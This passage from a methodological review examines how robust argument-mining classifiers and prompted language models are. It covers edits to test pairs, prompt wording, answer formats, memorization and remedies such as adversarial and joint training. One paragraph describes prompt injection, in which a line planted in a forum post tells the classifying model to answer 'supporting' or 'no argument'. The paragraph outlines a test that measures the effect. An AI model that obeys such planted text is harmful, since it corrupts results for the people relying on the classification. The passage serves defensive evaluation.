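3. the software's transcript, with the annotated units carried over to it

Missing boundaries cause the loss between the first two, and wrong words cause most of the further loss on the third. Running the relation model on both the annotated and the predicted units would show how much of each loss comes from segmentation errors.

### Edits for pairs of statements

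Edits like those used on single sentences can also test how models classify relations between statements. In the following table, the original pair is the reason "Uniforms spare poorer pupils the daily comparison of clothes" and the claim "Uniforms should be compulsory". The model has to classify how the first statement bears on the second.

| Edit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| None | support |
| Swap the two statements | no relation if the corpus records direction, otherwise support |
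| Negate the claim | attack |
| Negate the reason | attack or no relation |
| Delete "because" between the statements | support |

The correct label after swapping the two statements in a pair depends on the corpus. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, work with the student essays and treat each order of a pair as a separate prediction. A claim doesn't support its own reason, so the swapped pair should get "no relation". Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues define an inference as either statement supporting the other, so the label should stay the same. In the data of Bhargava and colleagues, the first statement of a pair always comes later in the conversation, so a swapped pair has no defined label. Where direction matters, swapping exposes a model that predicts support whenever two statements share a subject.

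Negating the claim is the easiest of these edits to score, because a reason for a proposal is usually a reason against its opposite. The edit should turn support into attack and attack into support, and leave unrelated pairs unrelated. Negating the reason is harder to score. If uniforms do not spare poorer pupils the comparison, that removes one argument for uniforms but is not necessarily an argument against them, so annotators would have to decide the label.

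Negated claims would also supply attack pairs, which are scarce. Baba and Chudziak's test set has 42. If a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The tester should negate claims in attack pairs and unrelated pairs too, or the word "not" would become a cue for attack.

Deleting the connective is a fair test only if people can still recognize the relation without it. *Cross-Genre Argument Mining* (2023) studies the reverse, using language models to fill in missing discourse markers.

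Opitz and Frank's altered test sets are the closest to the connective test, but the sets change all of the surrounding text, not just the marker. There seems to be nothing comparable for swapping or negation, and none of the relation studies described here reports either test.

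## Testing language models that work from a prompt

Most of the models in the tests so far were fine-tuned. A language model that works from a prompt has no labelled training topics, so holding a topic out means little. Its score depends more on the instruction's wording and definition of an argument, the label names and the required answer format. Public test sets are also a problem because their sentences, or even their labels, may have been in the model's original training data.

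Scores seem to vary less between topics for prompted language models than for fine-tuned ones. Pietroń and colleagues tested ten language models up to GPT-5.2, and a model's accuracy on one UKP topic was typically 2 to 4 points from its average across topics. The macro F1 of the BERT model that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues fine-tuned ranged from 0.473 to 0.715 across topics. The comparison is rough because accuracy and macro F1 are different measures.

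### When prompting beats fine-tuning

The most systematic comparison is *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2023), published at ACL 2024. It separates three kinds of shift between training and test text: a new topic, a new domain (another source or dataset) and a new language. Its prompting tests cover seven English tasks, four with new topics and three with new domains, but no new languages.

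The prompted models were GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat (70 billion parameters) and Orca-2 (13 billion). They were compared with DeBERTa-v3, a successor of BERT that is much smaller than the prompted models. DeBERTa-v3 was fine-tuned to fill a gap in a sentence that states the task. Averaged over the seven tasks, it had a macro F1 of 71.2, against 66.2 for Orca-2, 64.9 for GPT-3.5 and 60.4 for Llama-2-Chat.

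The results differ between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the table, the difference in label proportions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the training and test label distributions, which is zero when the proportions are the same.

| Task | What changes | DeBERTa-v3 without the shift | DeBERTa-v3 with the shift | Difference in label proportions | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
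| UKP argument classification | topic | 75.2 | 74.6 | 1.6 | fine-tuning |
| IBM evidence, 2018 version | topic | 80.6 | 78.6 | 7.1 | fine-tuning |
| Stance detection | dataset | 63.3 | 33.0 | 70.8 | prompting |
| Whether one text follows from another | dataset | 95.4 | 60.2 | 12.8 | prompting |

Waldis and colleagues explain the split by saying that a fine-tuned model learns how common each label is, which hurts it when the proportions change. They also say that fine-tuning is better when the main difference is in meaning, as with new topics. Their figures fit the first claim better than the second, since prompting did better on stance detection, which has the largest difference in meaning between training and test text of the seven tasks.

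Memorization could also explain part of the result. Waldis and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5 may have seen popular datasets, such as RTE and SemEval-2016, word for word. Each of the two tasks on which prompting won includes one of these datasets. RTE is one of the three datasets in the last row of the table, and SemEval-2016 is one of the three in the stance row.

Newer language models that work from a prompt have not clearly caught up with fine-tuned models on new topics. A larger DeBERTa-v3, with 300 million parameters, scored 78.7 on UKP topics absent from its training data. Pietroń and colleagues report an F1 of 77.3 for GPT-5.2 on UKP, averaged over four prompts. They conclude that recent language models largely surpass older approaches, but their comparison table includes BERT, at 57.7, and omits DeBERTa-v3. The two studies used different samples of the corpus, so the scores are best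 treated as about equal.

### The wording of the question and the names of the labels

Pietroń and colleagues wrote four prompts for the same task. Two ask for an answer in words (for, against or no argument), and two ask for a single letter (F, A or N). Each pair has a short prompt and a longer one. The team ran all four prompts on UKP and on Args.me, a collection from debate websites in which every item is an argument for or against a thesis.

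Models were more accurate on average when they answered in words rather than letters, most clearly on UKP. Longer prompts helped on Args.me. On UKP, the long prompt that asks for letters did notably badly and led models to label non-arguments as supporting arguments much more often than the other three prompts did. Pietroń and colleagues suspect the cause is the theses, which they had to reconstruct because UKP only has topics.

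The wording of that prompt may be just as much to blame. In the version that Pietroń and colleagues print in the 2025 edition of the study, the sentence is called "the argument", and the model must label it as for the thesis, against it or "neutral". With the short prompt with answers in words, the model decides whether the sentence is an argument at all. For example, the bare claim "Uniforms should be compulsory" is not an argument under the UKP guidelines, so a model that answers "for" is marked wrong even though that is a correct answer to the long prompt.

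A tester who wants to know whether label names matter should therefore change only the names. On the same sentences, one can:

- replace "no argument" with "neutral" and keep everything else
- replace F, A and N with X, Y and Z, and say which letter means what
- list the labels in a different order
- reword the question without changing the labels or the definition

Testers should run each version several times, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. As with retrained classifiers, a change matters only if it alters more answers than a rerun does. Pietroń and colleagues ran identical prompts three times at a moderate level of randomness. For models larger than Llama 8B, agreement between runs was typically above 0.8 (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). They left out GPT-5.2 because of cost.

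Their voting results give a lower limit on how often the four prompts led to different answers. The vote takes the most common answer and breaks ties using the model's own estimate of its certainty. On UKP, voting raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from an average of 78.0% for single prompts to 80.4%, and that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 77.2% to 82.1%. Voting can improve on the average only for sentences that got different answers. With four prompts and three labels, the winning answer always has at least two votes, so when the vote is correct, at least half of the prompts were too. The share of sentences with conflicting answers must therefore be at least twice the gain in accuracy, or 4.8% for GPT-5.2 and 9.8% for gpt-oss-120b. Some of these conflicts would also occur between repeated runs of one prompt.

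### Looking for arguments where there are none

The most common error in the study was to label a non-argument as an argument. Pietroń and colleagues suggest that a prompt about arguments leads the models to see arguments where there are none. *Comparing and Modeling Argumentation in German Political Communication across Arenas* (Vikhrova, Kühling and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence. The researchers annotated speeches in parliament, health committee meetings and government press conferences. The texts are all about COVID-19 and were annotated under the same guidelines, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of a change in genre. The researchers asked four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to list the argumentative passages.

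| Passages per 100 sentences | Speeches | Committee | Press conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 21.7 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| Phi4-mini | 14.4 | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

In the press conferences, 406 of the 490 test contributions contain no argument, but Gemma 3 returned an empty list for only 164. Vikhrova and colleagues think that models accept the assumptions in an instruction, in this case that the text contains arguments. This would explain Gemma 3's results on the press conferences but not the results on the speeches, where all four models found too few passages. Phi4-mini and Llama 3.1 reported roughly the same density of arguments everywhere, although the true density varies by a factor of six. A simpler explanation is that small models estimate poorly how common arguments are and don't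 adjust their estimates to the text.

When partial overlaps counted as matches, none of the models beat a rule that calls every sentence an argument, on either speeches or committee meetings. On speeches, the rule scored 0.73 and the best model 0.49. This result reflects the measure as much as the models, since the rule scored below zero on both kinds of text under a measure that corrects for chance.

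Pietroń and colleagues also found that the direction of errors depends on the topic. Of the death penalty sentences that gpt-oss-120b wrongly labelled as arguments, it labelled two thirds as opposing the death penalty. They treat this as bias, but 1,111 of the 1,568 real arguments on this topic in UKP (71%) oppose the death penalty, so a model that guessed in proportion to the corpus would produce a similar result. The errors on marijuana lean towards "supporting", which is better evidence of bias because the corpus has slightly more arguments against legalization than for it.

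One check is to run the prompt on a few hundred passages that people agree contain no argument, and count the false alarms with and without a sentence saying that the correct answer may be "none". Another is to reverse the topic, for example from "legalizing marijuana" to "banning marijuana". Any preference for one side that remains across both versions comes from the model.

### How much of the gap is about unfamiliar rules

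The prompts printed in Pietroń and colleagues' 2025 paper don't define an argument, so the scores partly measure how closely a model's ordinary use of the word matches the UKP guidelines. They checked this on a small scale by having one annotator relabel the 442 sentences, out of 2,000 about abortion, on which GPT-5.2 and the corpus disagreed. The annotator chose the model's label for 87 of them, which would raise its accuracy from 77.9% to 82.3%. The higher figure is probably too generous, since nobody rechecked the 1,558 sentences on which the model and the corpus agreed.

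*Swiss4Arg* compares a prompted model with a fine-tuned one on the official brochures for 53 Swiss federal votes between 2019 and 2025. Annotators labelled each segment of the brochures as a claim, a premise or non-argumentative. GPT-5.4 received a prompt that defined these labels but gave no examples, while SwissBERT, a small model for the Swiss national languages, was fine-tuned on part of the brochures. On the German text, GPT-5.4 had a macro F1 of 0.543 and SwissBERT had 0.866.

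The published precision and recall make it possible to work out roughly what went wrong on the 2,880 or so German segments.

| | GPT-5.4, prompt only | SwissBERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and premises confused | about 740 | about 320 |
| Argumentative and non-argumentative segments confused | about 450 | about 50 |
| All errors | about 1,190 | about 370 |

GPT-5.4 did best on Romansh, which has about 38,000 speakers, with a score of 0.582, so language isn't the obstacle. Disagreement among the annotators doesn't explain the gap either, because pairs of annotators had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58, while the alpha between GPT-5.4 and the final labels works out to about 0.30 from the German figures.

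Unfamiliar rules probably explain much of this, though. The annotators attended a one-hour workshop, labelled a practice batch and received individual written feedback. The most common comment asked them to separate claims from non-argumentative text more carefully, so people found this boundary hard at first too. GPT-5.4 had only the prompt, whose definitions overlap. For example, a reference to a law makes a segment a premise, but a description of the legal situation makes it non-argumentative. SwissBERT also learned from its training data that about 60% of segments are premises, and it rarely labelled a premise as a claim. The prompt did not include these proportions.

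However, a written definition in the prompt is sometimes not enough. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collected 46 tasks from 33 datasets and included the datasets' own definitions in the prompts where possible. GPT-4.1, the best of the eleven models tested, still averaged only 0.536 on the 16 argument mining tasks.

The *Swiss4Arg* experiment can't separate the rules from the model, because SwissBERT had both different training and more information. Adding people to the comparison would help:

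1. Give three people only the text of GPT-5.4's prompt and have them label 300 segments. If they also score around 0.54, the instructions are the problem.
2. Give GPT-5.4 the full guidelines that the annotators used.
3. Add a practice round, with corrected examples from brochures outside the test set.

The improvement from each step shows how much that piece of information helped. The error that remains after the third step is a better estimate of the model's own weakness, though some of it will still come from disagreement between annotators.

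### Examples, and what carries over between tasks

Adding examples to the prompt is the usual way to convey rules that are hard to write down. In *ArgBench*, four random examples raised GPT-4.1's average on the mining tasks from 0.536 to 0.597 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.490 to 0.527. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell slightly, from 0.388 to 0.367. Because the examples are chosen at random, a tester should draw several sets and report the spread of scores.

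Asking a model to reason step by step before answering has mixed effects. It barely changed GPT-4.1's mining score in *ArgBench*. In Pietroń and colleagues' study, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on UKP from 72.5% to 76.8% and lowered it on Args.me from 80.8% to 76.6%.

Ajjour and colleagues also tested whether training on other argumentation tasks helps a model with a new one, by fine-tuning models on all the tasks but one. Transfer was weak for most tasks. At segmenting web texts, Mistral-22B scored 0.167 after training on the other tasks and 0.270 after training on that task, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 with no extra training. Transfer was much better for detecting personal attacks, with a score of 0.890 after training on the other tasks and 0.912 after training on that task.

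### The form of the answer

A language model may answer in a format that the tester's program can't read, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can only return one of its labels. The language model's score therefore also reflects how well it follows the required format.

In *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please* (2024), de Wynter and Yuan kept the task description fixed and changed only the form of the input and output, which changed the scores substantially. They used scientific peer reviews and the papers' authors' replies. The first task was to find the sentences that make up each argument. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) had a micro F1, which pools all sentences before computing the score, of 64.5 when it copied out the sentences and 70.6 when the sentences were numbered and it returned the numbers. GPT-3.5 scored 39.9 and 62.0. The second task was to match each point in a review with the reply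 to it. GPT-4 had an F1 of 53.8 when it copied out the text, compared with 39.9 for the best fine-tuned system, but only 9.9, worse than guessing, when it returned a table of zeros and ones.

They conclude that the models were not reasoning about the arguments, since a model that understood them should cope with a minor change of format. This goes further than the evidence, because some formats add work unrelated to arguments, such as counting unnumbered lines or filling a large table without shifting entries by a row. The copying format also counted a sentence as correct only if it matched the original exactly, so a small copying mistake was scored as a failure to find the argument. The results do show that a score in one format is a poor guide to the score in another. Scores also peaked at about four examples and then fell, except when the model worked step by step.

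Small models often make mistakes when copying passages from a text. Vikhrova and colleagues tried eight prompts that differed in length, definition, output instructions and language, and chose the one that produced the fewest misquotations for each model. One prompt failed for all four models, and the best prompt differed from model to model. Even with the chosen prompts, between 6% (Gemma 3) and 16% (Phi4-mini) of the returned quotations were not faithful to the text. Checking for misquotations needs no labelled data, so a tester can do it on any new source. But the prompt that produces the fewest misquotations is not necessarily the one that finds the right passages.

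The way a study handles unusable answers can also distort its scores. Vikhrova and colleagues counted them as empty lists and reported how many there were. Phi4-mini gave 56 such answers to the 490 press conference contributions. Since 83% of those contributions contain no argument, an unusable answer was usually marked correct. *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education* (2025), which tested models on student essays, asked the model again and discarded the text if the problem persisted. Llama 3.1 8B once replied that the task was too complex for it. Discarding such texts inflates a model's score, because they are probably harder than average. If a model is right on 80% of its usable answers and 10% of its answers are unusable, it has handled 72% of the texts correctly.

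*Swiss4Arg* has a related gap. It queried GPT-5.4 again if fewer than 80% of the segments in a brochure had a valid label, but it doesn't explain how it scored any segments that still had no valid label. Counting them as non-argumentative would have produced the same kind of errors that GPT-5.4 made.

To separate formatting errors from errors of judgment, a tester can run the same sentences several times, asking for the answer as a label in words, as a letter and as a line number. For each form, the tester can report the share of unusable answers, the score on usable answers and the score with unusable answers counted as wrong. *ArgBench* did not use structured formats such as JSON, to avoid favouring models trained to produce them. Even so, 78% of Qwen3-32B's step-by-step answers on the argument reasoning tasks never reached a conclusion, and its score on those tasks fell from 0.484 to 0.358.

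### Memory of public test sets

UKP has been public since 2018, and its sentences come from web pages that were public before that. A model may have memorized the debate, the sentence or the label, but only the label directly provides the answer. GPT-5.2's labels differed from UKP's on about a fifth of the abortion sentences, so it can't have been reproducing all the labels from memory, though it may have memorized some of them.

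A model's knowledge of the debate is harder to rule out than its exposure to the corpus, and it can hurt as well as help. Pietroń and colleagues attribute about 1,146 errors to models using context from the public debate that wasn't in the sentence. A high score on abortion or gun control may therefore be misleading for a system that will be used on new controversies, even if the model has never seen the corpus.

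Three tests address different parts of this:

- Give the model the first half of each test sentence and ask it to continue. If it completes many of them word for word, it has seen the text. Sentences from pages published after the model's training data ends serve as a control.
- Have people who learned the corpus guidelines label new sentences on the same topics, written after that date. A lower score on these than on the old sentences suggests memory, provided the new sentences are no harder.
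- Reword the test sentences and have annotators confirm the labels. A drop could come from memory or from weak robustness to rewording, so this test is useful mainly together with the other two.

New labels on old texts solve part of the problem. The Swiss brochures were online for years, but the labels appeared only in 2026.

### Edits and hidden instructions

The edits from earlier sections can also be used to test prompted models, and the error analysis by Pietroń and colleagues suggests where to start. They counted about 6,900 errors in sentences with contrast words such as "but" or "although". One sentence from the gun control topic declares strong support for the second amendment, then says that something must be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The model labelled it "no argument". The count doesn't show that contrast causes errors, because they don't report how many such sentences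 the models labelled correctly. A direct test would be to delete the concession about the second amendment and prompt the model again. If the label changes to "supporting", the concession caused the error.

Prompted models also have a weakness that fine-tuned classifiers don't share. They receive the instruction and the text to be classified as one stream of words, so a sentence in the text can act as an instruction. Someone who wants a forum post to count as an argument could add a line telling the model to answer "supporting". A basic test uses three versions of non-arguments such as "The council votes in May": the original, one with an added instruction to answer "supporting", and one with a harmless added sentence of the same length. The correct label for all three is "no argument". The effect of the instruction is the share of answers that change when it is added, minus the share that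 change when the harmless sentence is added. The test should also include arguments with an added instruction to answer "no argument", because hiding an argument from a search may be as useful to someone as planting one.

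## What makes a model more robust

Each remedy below targets a particular failure and has a drawback, such as needing more labelled sentences or computing time, or reducing accuracy on other text. To judge a remedy, we need to know whether researchers tested the repaired model on that failure, because they often measured something easier instead.

### Training on reworded sentences

Adversarial training retrains a model after adding edited copies of the training sentences, each with its original label. A model trained on the same argument with and without "furthermore" should learn to ignore the word. Mayer and colleagues did this with their own edits, which required no new labelling but made the training set about twenty times larger. The table gives macro F1 in percent.

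| Test sentences | Standard training | With edited copies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKP, known topics | 73.70 | 80.22 | +6.52 |
| UKP, new topics | 60.9 | 59.3 | −1.6 |
| IBM (2018 version), new topics | 77.58 | 78.57 | +0.99 |

Mayer and colleagues tested the retrained models only on unedited sentences. The results therefore show that BERT became more accurate on familiar topics, but not whether it resists the edits any better. Mayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness, but they define robustness as accuracy on unseen text from the same domain, which adding ordinary training sentences would also improve.

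The 6.5-point gain may come from extra training rather than from the rewordings. The retrained model made three passes over twenty times the data, which takes as many training steps as 60 passes over the original sentences. Training the standard model for 60 passes would show how much of the gain comes from extra training alone.

Some of the added sentences are also faulty. Judging by the number of edits per test sentence, about two in five were noun replacements, which failed the user study more than half the time. Mayer and colleagues argue that ungrammatical examples are still useful for training. But if an edit destroys the argument and the copy keeps its old label, the model is trained on a wrong label.

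Adversarial training widened the gap between known and new UKP topics from 12.8 to 20.9 points. Mayer and colleagues expected overfitting to lower scores on new topics, and they consider the 1.6-point loss too small to count as a sign of it. Without the spread over several runs, we can't tell whether that loss is real. The gain on IBM is about the size of the sampling error for 1,718 test sentences. The safest reading is that adversarial training made no difference on new topics. Mayer and colleagues explain this by saying that recognizing a new argument takes knowledge of its subject, which rewordings of old arguments can't supply.

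One can test a retrained model's resistance to edits by editing the test sentences and comparing how often the edits succeed against it and against the standard model. At least one kind of edit should be absent from the training data, because a model can learn to ignore the conjunctions in its training edits and still react to others. The test also needs edits that change the correct label, since training on synonyms made antonym attacks more successful in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

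### Training on many datasets at once

*Stance Detection Benchmark* (Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych) combines ten stance datasets, which together have about 99,000 training examples from tweets, news, debate forums, Wikipedia, a fact-checking site and web search results. One of them is UKP without its non-arguments, so on that dataset the model only has to tell supporting arguments from opposing ones. The datasets share the layers of one large BERT model, but each keeps its own labels and has its own output layer. Training took only about an hour and a half per pass on one graphics processor.

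Joint training raised the average macro F1 from 0.618 to 0.659. Starting from a version of BERT already trained on GLUE, a collection of general language tasks, raised it to 0.670. Nearly half of the total gain comes from the smallest dataset, IBM claims with 935 training examples, where the score rose from 0.535 to 0.777. On UKP the score stayed at 0.617.

The researchers then edited every test item in three ways. They added two typos to each input, put the statement "false is not true" at the start of every sentence, or translated the text into German and back.

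| Test text | BERT, one dataset at a time | GLUE, then ten datasets together |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.618 | 0.670 |
| Typos | 0.557 | 0.577 |
| "False is not true" added | 0.591 | 0.587 |
| Translated and back | 0.601 | 0.638 |

The jointly trained model's score drops more under every edit, which Schiller and colleagues call a severe loss of robustness. It still scores higher on two of the three edited test sets and only slightly lower on the third, so on these averages it is the better choice for messy text. UKP is an exception. The joint model scored 0.540 there with typos and 0.583 with the added statement, against 0.586 and 0.621 for the model trained on UKP alone. Joint training brought no gain on clean UKP text and lowered scores on edited text by about four points.

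The experiment can't show that joint training caused the larger drops, because the two models also differ in whether they learned the GLUE tasks first. The study includes models with only one of these two changes, but the researchers didn't test those on edited text. The edit that adds a statement also removes some of the original from long texts, because the researchers cut every input at 100 word fragments.

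Schiller and colleagues suspect that the joint model had overfitted to biases in its large training set, so they tried training it on smaller shares of the data. With a tenth of the data, the three edits lowered its score by an average of 3.0 points instead of 7.1, weighted by how many of the edits were valid. But its score on unedited text also fell, from 67.0 to 58.6, so after the edits it scored about 55.6, compared with 59.9 for the model trained on all the data. They recommend training methods that identify biased examples and give them less weight, but did not test these methods.

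### A large drop as a good sign

In 2025, Feger and colleagues reported that joint training improves generalization and reduces reliance on shortcuts. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Stance benchmark | Feger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | the ten datasets used in training | a dataset left out of training |
| Edit | add typos, add a true statement, or paraphrase | delete function words, discourse markers and punctuation |
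| Desired result | a small drop | a large drop |
| Output | a separate layer for each dataset | one argument or no-argument label for all |

Feger and colleagues interpret a large drop as a sign that a model uses the words that hold an argument together. Joint training could produce both findings if it makes a model give more weight to function words. Deleting those words would then lower its performance more, and an extra "not" would mislead it more often. The first effect would count as progress in one study and the second as damage in the other. Neither study ran the other's edit, so this explanation is untested.

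The evidence that joint training reduces reliance on shortcuts is also weak. Deleting the words lowered the scores of BERT and RoBERTa slightly more after joint training than before, but their scores were also higher by then. As a share of the model's margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing, BERT's loss fell from about a quarter with one training set to a fifth with 16. The shares for WRAP and DistilBERT fell by about half. Only RoBERTa's share rose, from zero to a fifth, as the claim would predict. These shares are rough because the published scores have two decimals.

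The evidence for joint training is much stronger on new datasets, where it raised the average scores of all four models. If the model has a separate output layer for each dataset, each dataset keeps its own definition, but the user has to decide which layer to trust on a new source. A single label works on any source, but it averages over conflicting definitions. Hardalov and co-authors tried to avoid this problem in stance detection. According to *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021), they worked with 16 datasets and developed a method that predicts labels that were not in its training data.

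### Sorting tweets before classifying them

WRAP aims to reduce a model's reliance on subject vocabulary through extra training before the classification task. It adds a stage of contrastive learning to BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets. This stage trains the model to represent similar tweets as vectors that are close together and different tweets as vectors that are far apart.

Similarity here depends on two properties, whether a tweet draws an inference and whether it gives information. They come from the corpus that Feger and Dietze describe in *TACO* (2024), with 1,814 tweets from 200 conversations on six topics. The combinations give four kinds of tweet:

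| Kind | Inference | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | yes | yes |
| Statement | yes | no |
| Notification | no | yes |
| None | no | no |

A classifier trained afterwards starts from vectors that already reflect these differences. Each label takes a lot of work, since six experts annotated the tweets (Krippendorff's alpha 0.718), but there are few labels.

Feger and Dietze also made an augmented copy of the corpus to loosen the link between a tweet's kind and its subject. The copied tweets change subject but stay the same kind. In examples from their code repository, *BERTweet's TACO Fiesta*, a comparison about the Brexit countdown clock becomes one about a Christmas countdown advert, and a judge who rejected an abortion ban in Texas now rejects a travel ban. Some copies are poor, such as one that turns a reflection on stupidity and patriotism into near nonsense.

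WRAP's best-known transfer result is on TACO, but its pre-training very probably included TACO tweets. The repository describes the augmented dataset as a copy of TACO, reports a test on held-out tweets about abortion, and lists a script for retraining WRAP before publication. It doesn't list the tweets used to train the published model, so the overlap might be with the originals, the copies or both. Because TACO is probably not unseen text for WRAP in any of these cases, WRAP's scores on it should be left out of comparisons with other models.

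WRAP's lead shrinks without TACO. It averages 0.658 after training on all the other datasets, against 0.651 for RoBERTa. In the transfer matrix, its average falls from 0.61 to about 0.60, against 0.58 for BERT, so it probably keeps a small lead there.

The repository's own tests compare WRAP with plain BERTweet and an intermediate version called Augmented BERTweet. The table gives each model's F1, in percent, for sorting TACO tweets into the four kinds. "Fixed" means that only the classifier on top was trained on the labelled tweets, and "adjusted" means that the whole network was.

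| Model | Known topics, fixed | New topics, fixed | Known topics, adjusted | New topics, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 42.9 | 39.0 | 71.1 | 68.1 |
| Augmented BERTweet | 67.1 | 66.4 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| WRAP | 71.1 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 73.5 |

WRAP performs almost as well on new topics as on familiar ones when its vectors stay fixed, but that would be expected if its contrastive training included those topics. The held-out abortion tweets give a cleaner comparison. On them, WRAP's F1 was 74.0, compared with 74.7 for Augmented BERTweet and 66.7 for plain BERTweet. The extra training helped, but WRAP's version had no advantage over Augmented BERTweet's simpler one.

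### More topics or more sentences per topic

*Diversity Over Size* found that spreading a fixed number of labelled sentences over more topics improved scores slightly, by at most a point or two. Labelling costs about the same either way, but someone has to choose the extra topics and find text on each. The 4,320 sentences that brought RoBERTa close to its best score could be 36 on each of 120 topics or 540 on each of eight.

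Results from adversarial training support the same choice. Mayer and colleagues added about nineteen edited copies of every sentence and gained nothing on new UKP topics, so more text on the old topics is unlikely to help with new ones. Labeling many sentences on each of a few topics makes more sense for a system that will only work on those topics, since labels on the topic itself help a great deal there.

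Existing corpora can also replace new labels. With a tenth of the training data, the joint model in the stance benchmark scored 0.586. BERT trained on one dataset at a time scored 0.490 with a tenth of the data and 0.556 with three tenths. A team with few labels may therefore gain more by adding other people's datasets than by tripling its own, although GLUE may explain part of the joint model's lead. That lead shrinks as labels accumulate, from 9.5 points with a tenth of the data to 5.1 with all of it.

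### Fine-tuning one language model on many corpora

Feger observes in a dissertation that most argument systems have been validated only on the datasets they were designed for. This is also true of recent work with larger models. In *AMELIA*, Savingy and Yun (2025) converted 19 corpora into one format and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on eight tasks. To save memory, they trained a small set of added weights, using 4,000 examples per task. They tested one model per task, one model for all eight, and a merged model that combines the weight changes of the eight single-task models without further training. The table shows F1 in percent on three of the tasks.

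| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Claim or premise | Claim or no claim | Support, attack or no relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 73.5 | 51.5 | 28.3 |
| Prompt with one example per label | 75.5 | 67.8 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuned on this task | 89.6 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Fine-tuned on all eight tasks | 90.7 | 84.7 | 88.3 |
| Merged from eight models | 78.7 | 70.7 | 72.5 |

Savingy and Yun test each model only on held-out parts of the corpora it was trained on, not on an unseen corpus or on edited text. They conclude that transfer between the tasks is effective, but the model trained on all eight tasks is only about as good as the eight separate models. This shows that the tasks don't interfere with each other, which is useful for anyone who would rather maintain one model than eight.

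Some scores in the study suggest that fine-tuning a model on one task makes it worse at others. Seven of the single-task models were trained on tasks other than telling claims from premises, and six of them were worse at telling the two apart than Llama was before any fine-tuning. The model trained on claim detection scored 50.2, compared with 73.5 for Llama before fine-tuning. Training on all the tasks together avoids this loss, but only for tasks that were part of the training.

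The mixture is also less varied than 19 corpora would suggest. For claim detection, 3,592 of the 4,000 training sentences come from IAM. The other 408 come from two IBM corpora, and 84% of them are claims, compared with 46% of the IAM sentences. A model could learn to answer "claim" whenever a sentence looks as if it came from IBM, and this would raise its test score because the test set has the same mixture. Training on IAM and one IBM corpus, then testing on the other IBM corpus, would be a better test with the same data.

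Part of the gain over prompting probably comes from answer format. Without examples, Llama scored 14.1 on deciding between "for" and "against", far below what guessing would score, but one example per label raised this to 80.0. The 80.0 is therefore the fairer comparison for the fine-tuned model's 94.6. The DeBERTa baseline scored 33.3 on that task, which is the macro F1 of a model that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-label test.

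### Refining the criteria in a prompt

A prompted model can fail because it applies its own idea of an argument where the corpus has another. Yin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Argumentative Essay Understanding via TIDE*, address this by having language models write and revise the criteria in the prompt. One model, the Guider, drafts the criteria, and another, the Solver, uses them to label a small batch of student essays. The procedure, called TIDE, then goes as follows:

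1. Find the essay with the largest error.
2. Have a judge, also a language model, compare the Solver's explanation of its answer with an explanation written in support of the annotators' label.
3. If the Solver's explanation wins, treat the annotation as doubtful and leave the criteria alone.
4. Otherwise, have the Guider write several revised versions and keep the one with the smallest error on the batch.

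The model's weights never change, and people can read and correct the resulting criteria. But optimization uses many tokens. With DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, it took 4.46 million tokens for labelling the parts of an argument and 13.27 million for identifying relations.

Yin and colleagues use "robust" in their title to mean that a few noisy training essays should not spoil the criteria. They tested on other essays from the same corpora, but not on edited essays or on a corpus the criteria weren't written for. They also didn't deliberately add wrong labels, which would have tested the claim about noise directly. They say use outside education is uncertain.

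The debate in steps 2 and 3 should protect against noise, but it almost never had an effect in the argument mining tasks. Over 240 rounds, the Solver won five debates about argument parts and two about relations, so the procedure kept the old criteria in about 2% and 1% of rounds. The experiment that removes the debate covers only essay scoring, where the debate helped.

TIDE's gains on argument parts may be partly chance. On a corpus of Chinese school essays, TIDE had a macro F1 of 56.9, against 48.7 for a simpler method that revises the criteria without a debate or a choice of candidates. When TIDE wrote only one candidate per revision, it scored 41.0. Because the debate hardly ever intervenes, this version is almost the same procedure as the simpler method, yet it scored nearly eight points lower. The full version's lead of about eight points is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.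 On the English student essays, TIDE scored 83.4 and ordinary step-by-step prompting 82.8.

Qwen2.5-14B scored 45.5 on the Chinese essays with criteria refined by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 40.2 with criteria it had refined itself. Written criteria can apparently transfer from one model to another, and reusing them takes less compute than running the large model on every essay. For robustness, the important question is whether they also transfer from one kind of text to another, and testing this would require a second corpus annotated under the same rules.

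### Which remedy for which failure

The last column rates the evidence that the remedy fixes the failure in its row.

| Failure | Remedy | What the tests found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions change after a harmless rewording | adversarial training | higher scores on unedited sentences about known topics; no new test with edits | weak |
| Typos and inserted words lower the score | joint training on many datasets | larger drops in stance detection, though the average score after edits was often still higher | mixed |
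| Arguments on new topics go undetected | more topics for the same number of sentences | gains of at most one or two points | moderate, for a small effect |
| Scores fall on a new dataset | joint training on many datasets | higher average scores for all four models; variety and volume not separated | moderate |
| The model relies on subject vocabulary | contrastive pre-training (WRAP) | a small lead once TACO is left out | weak |
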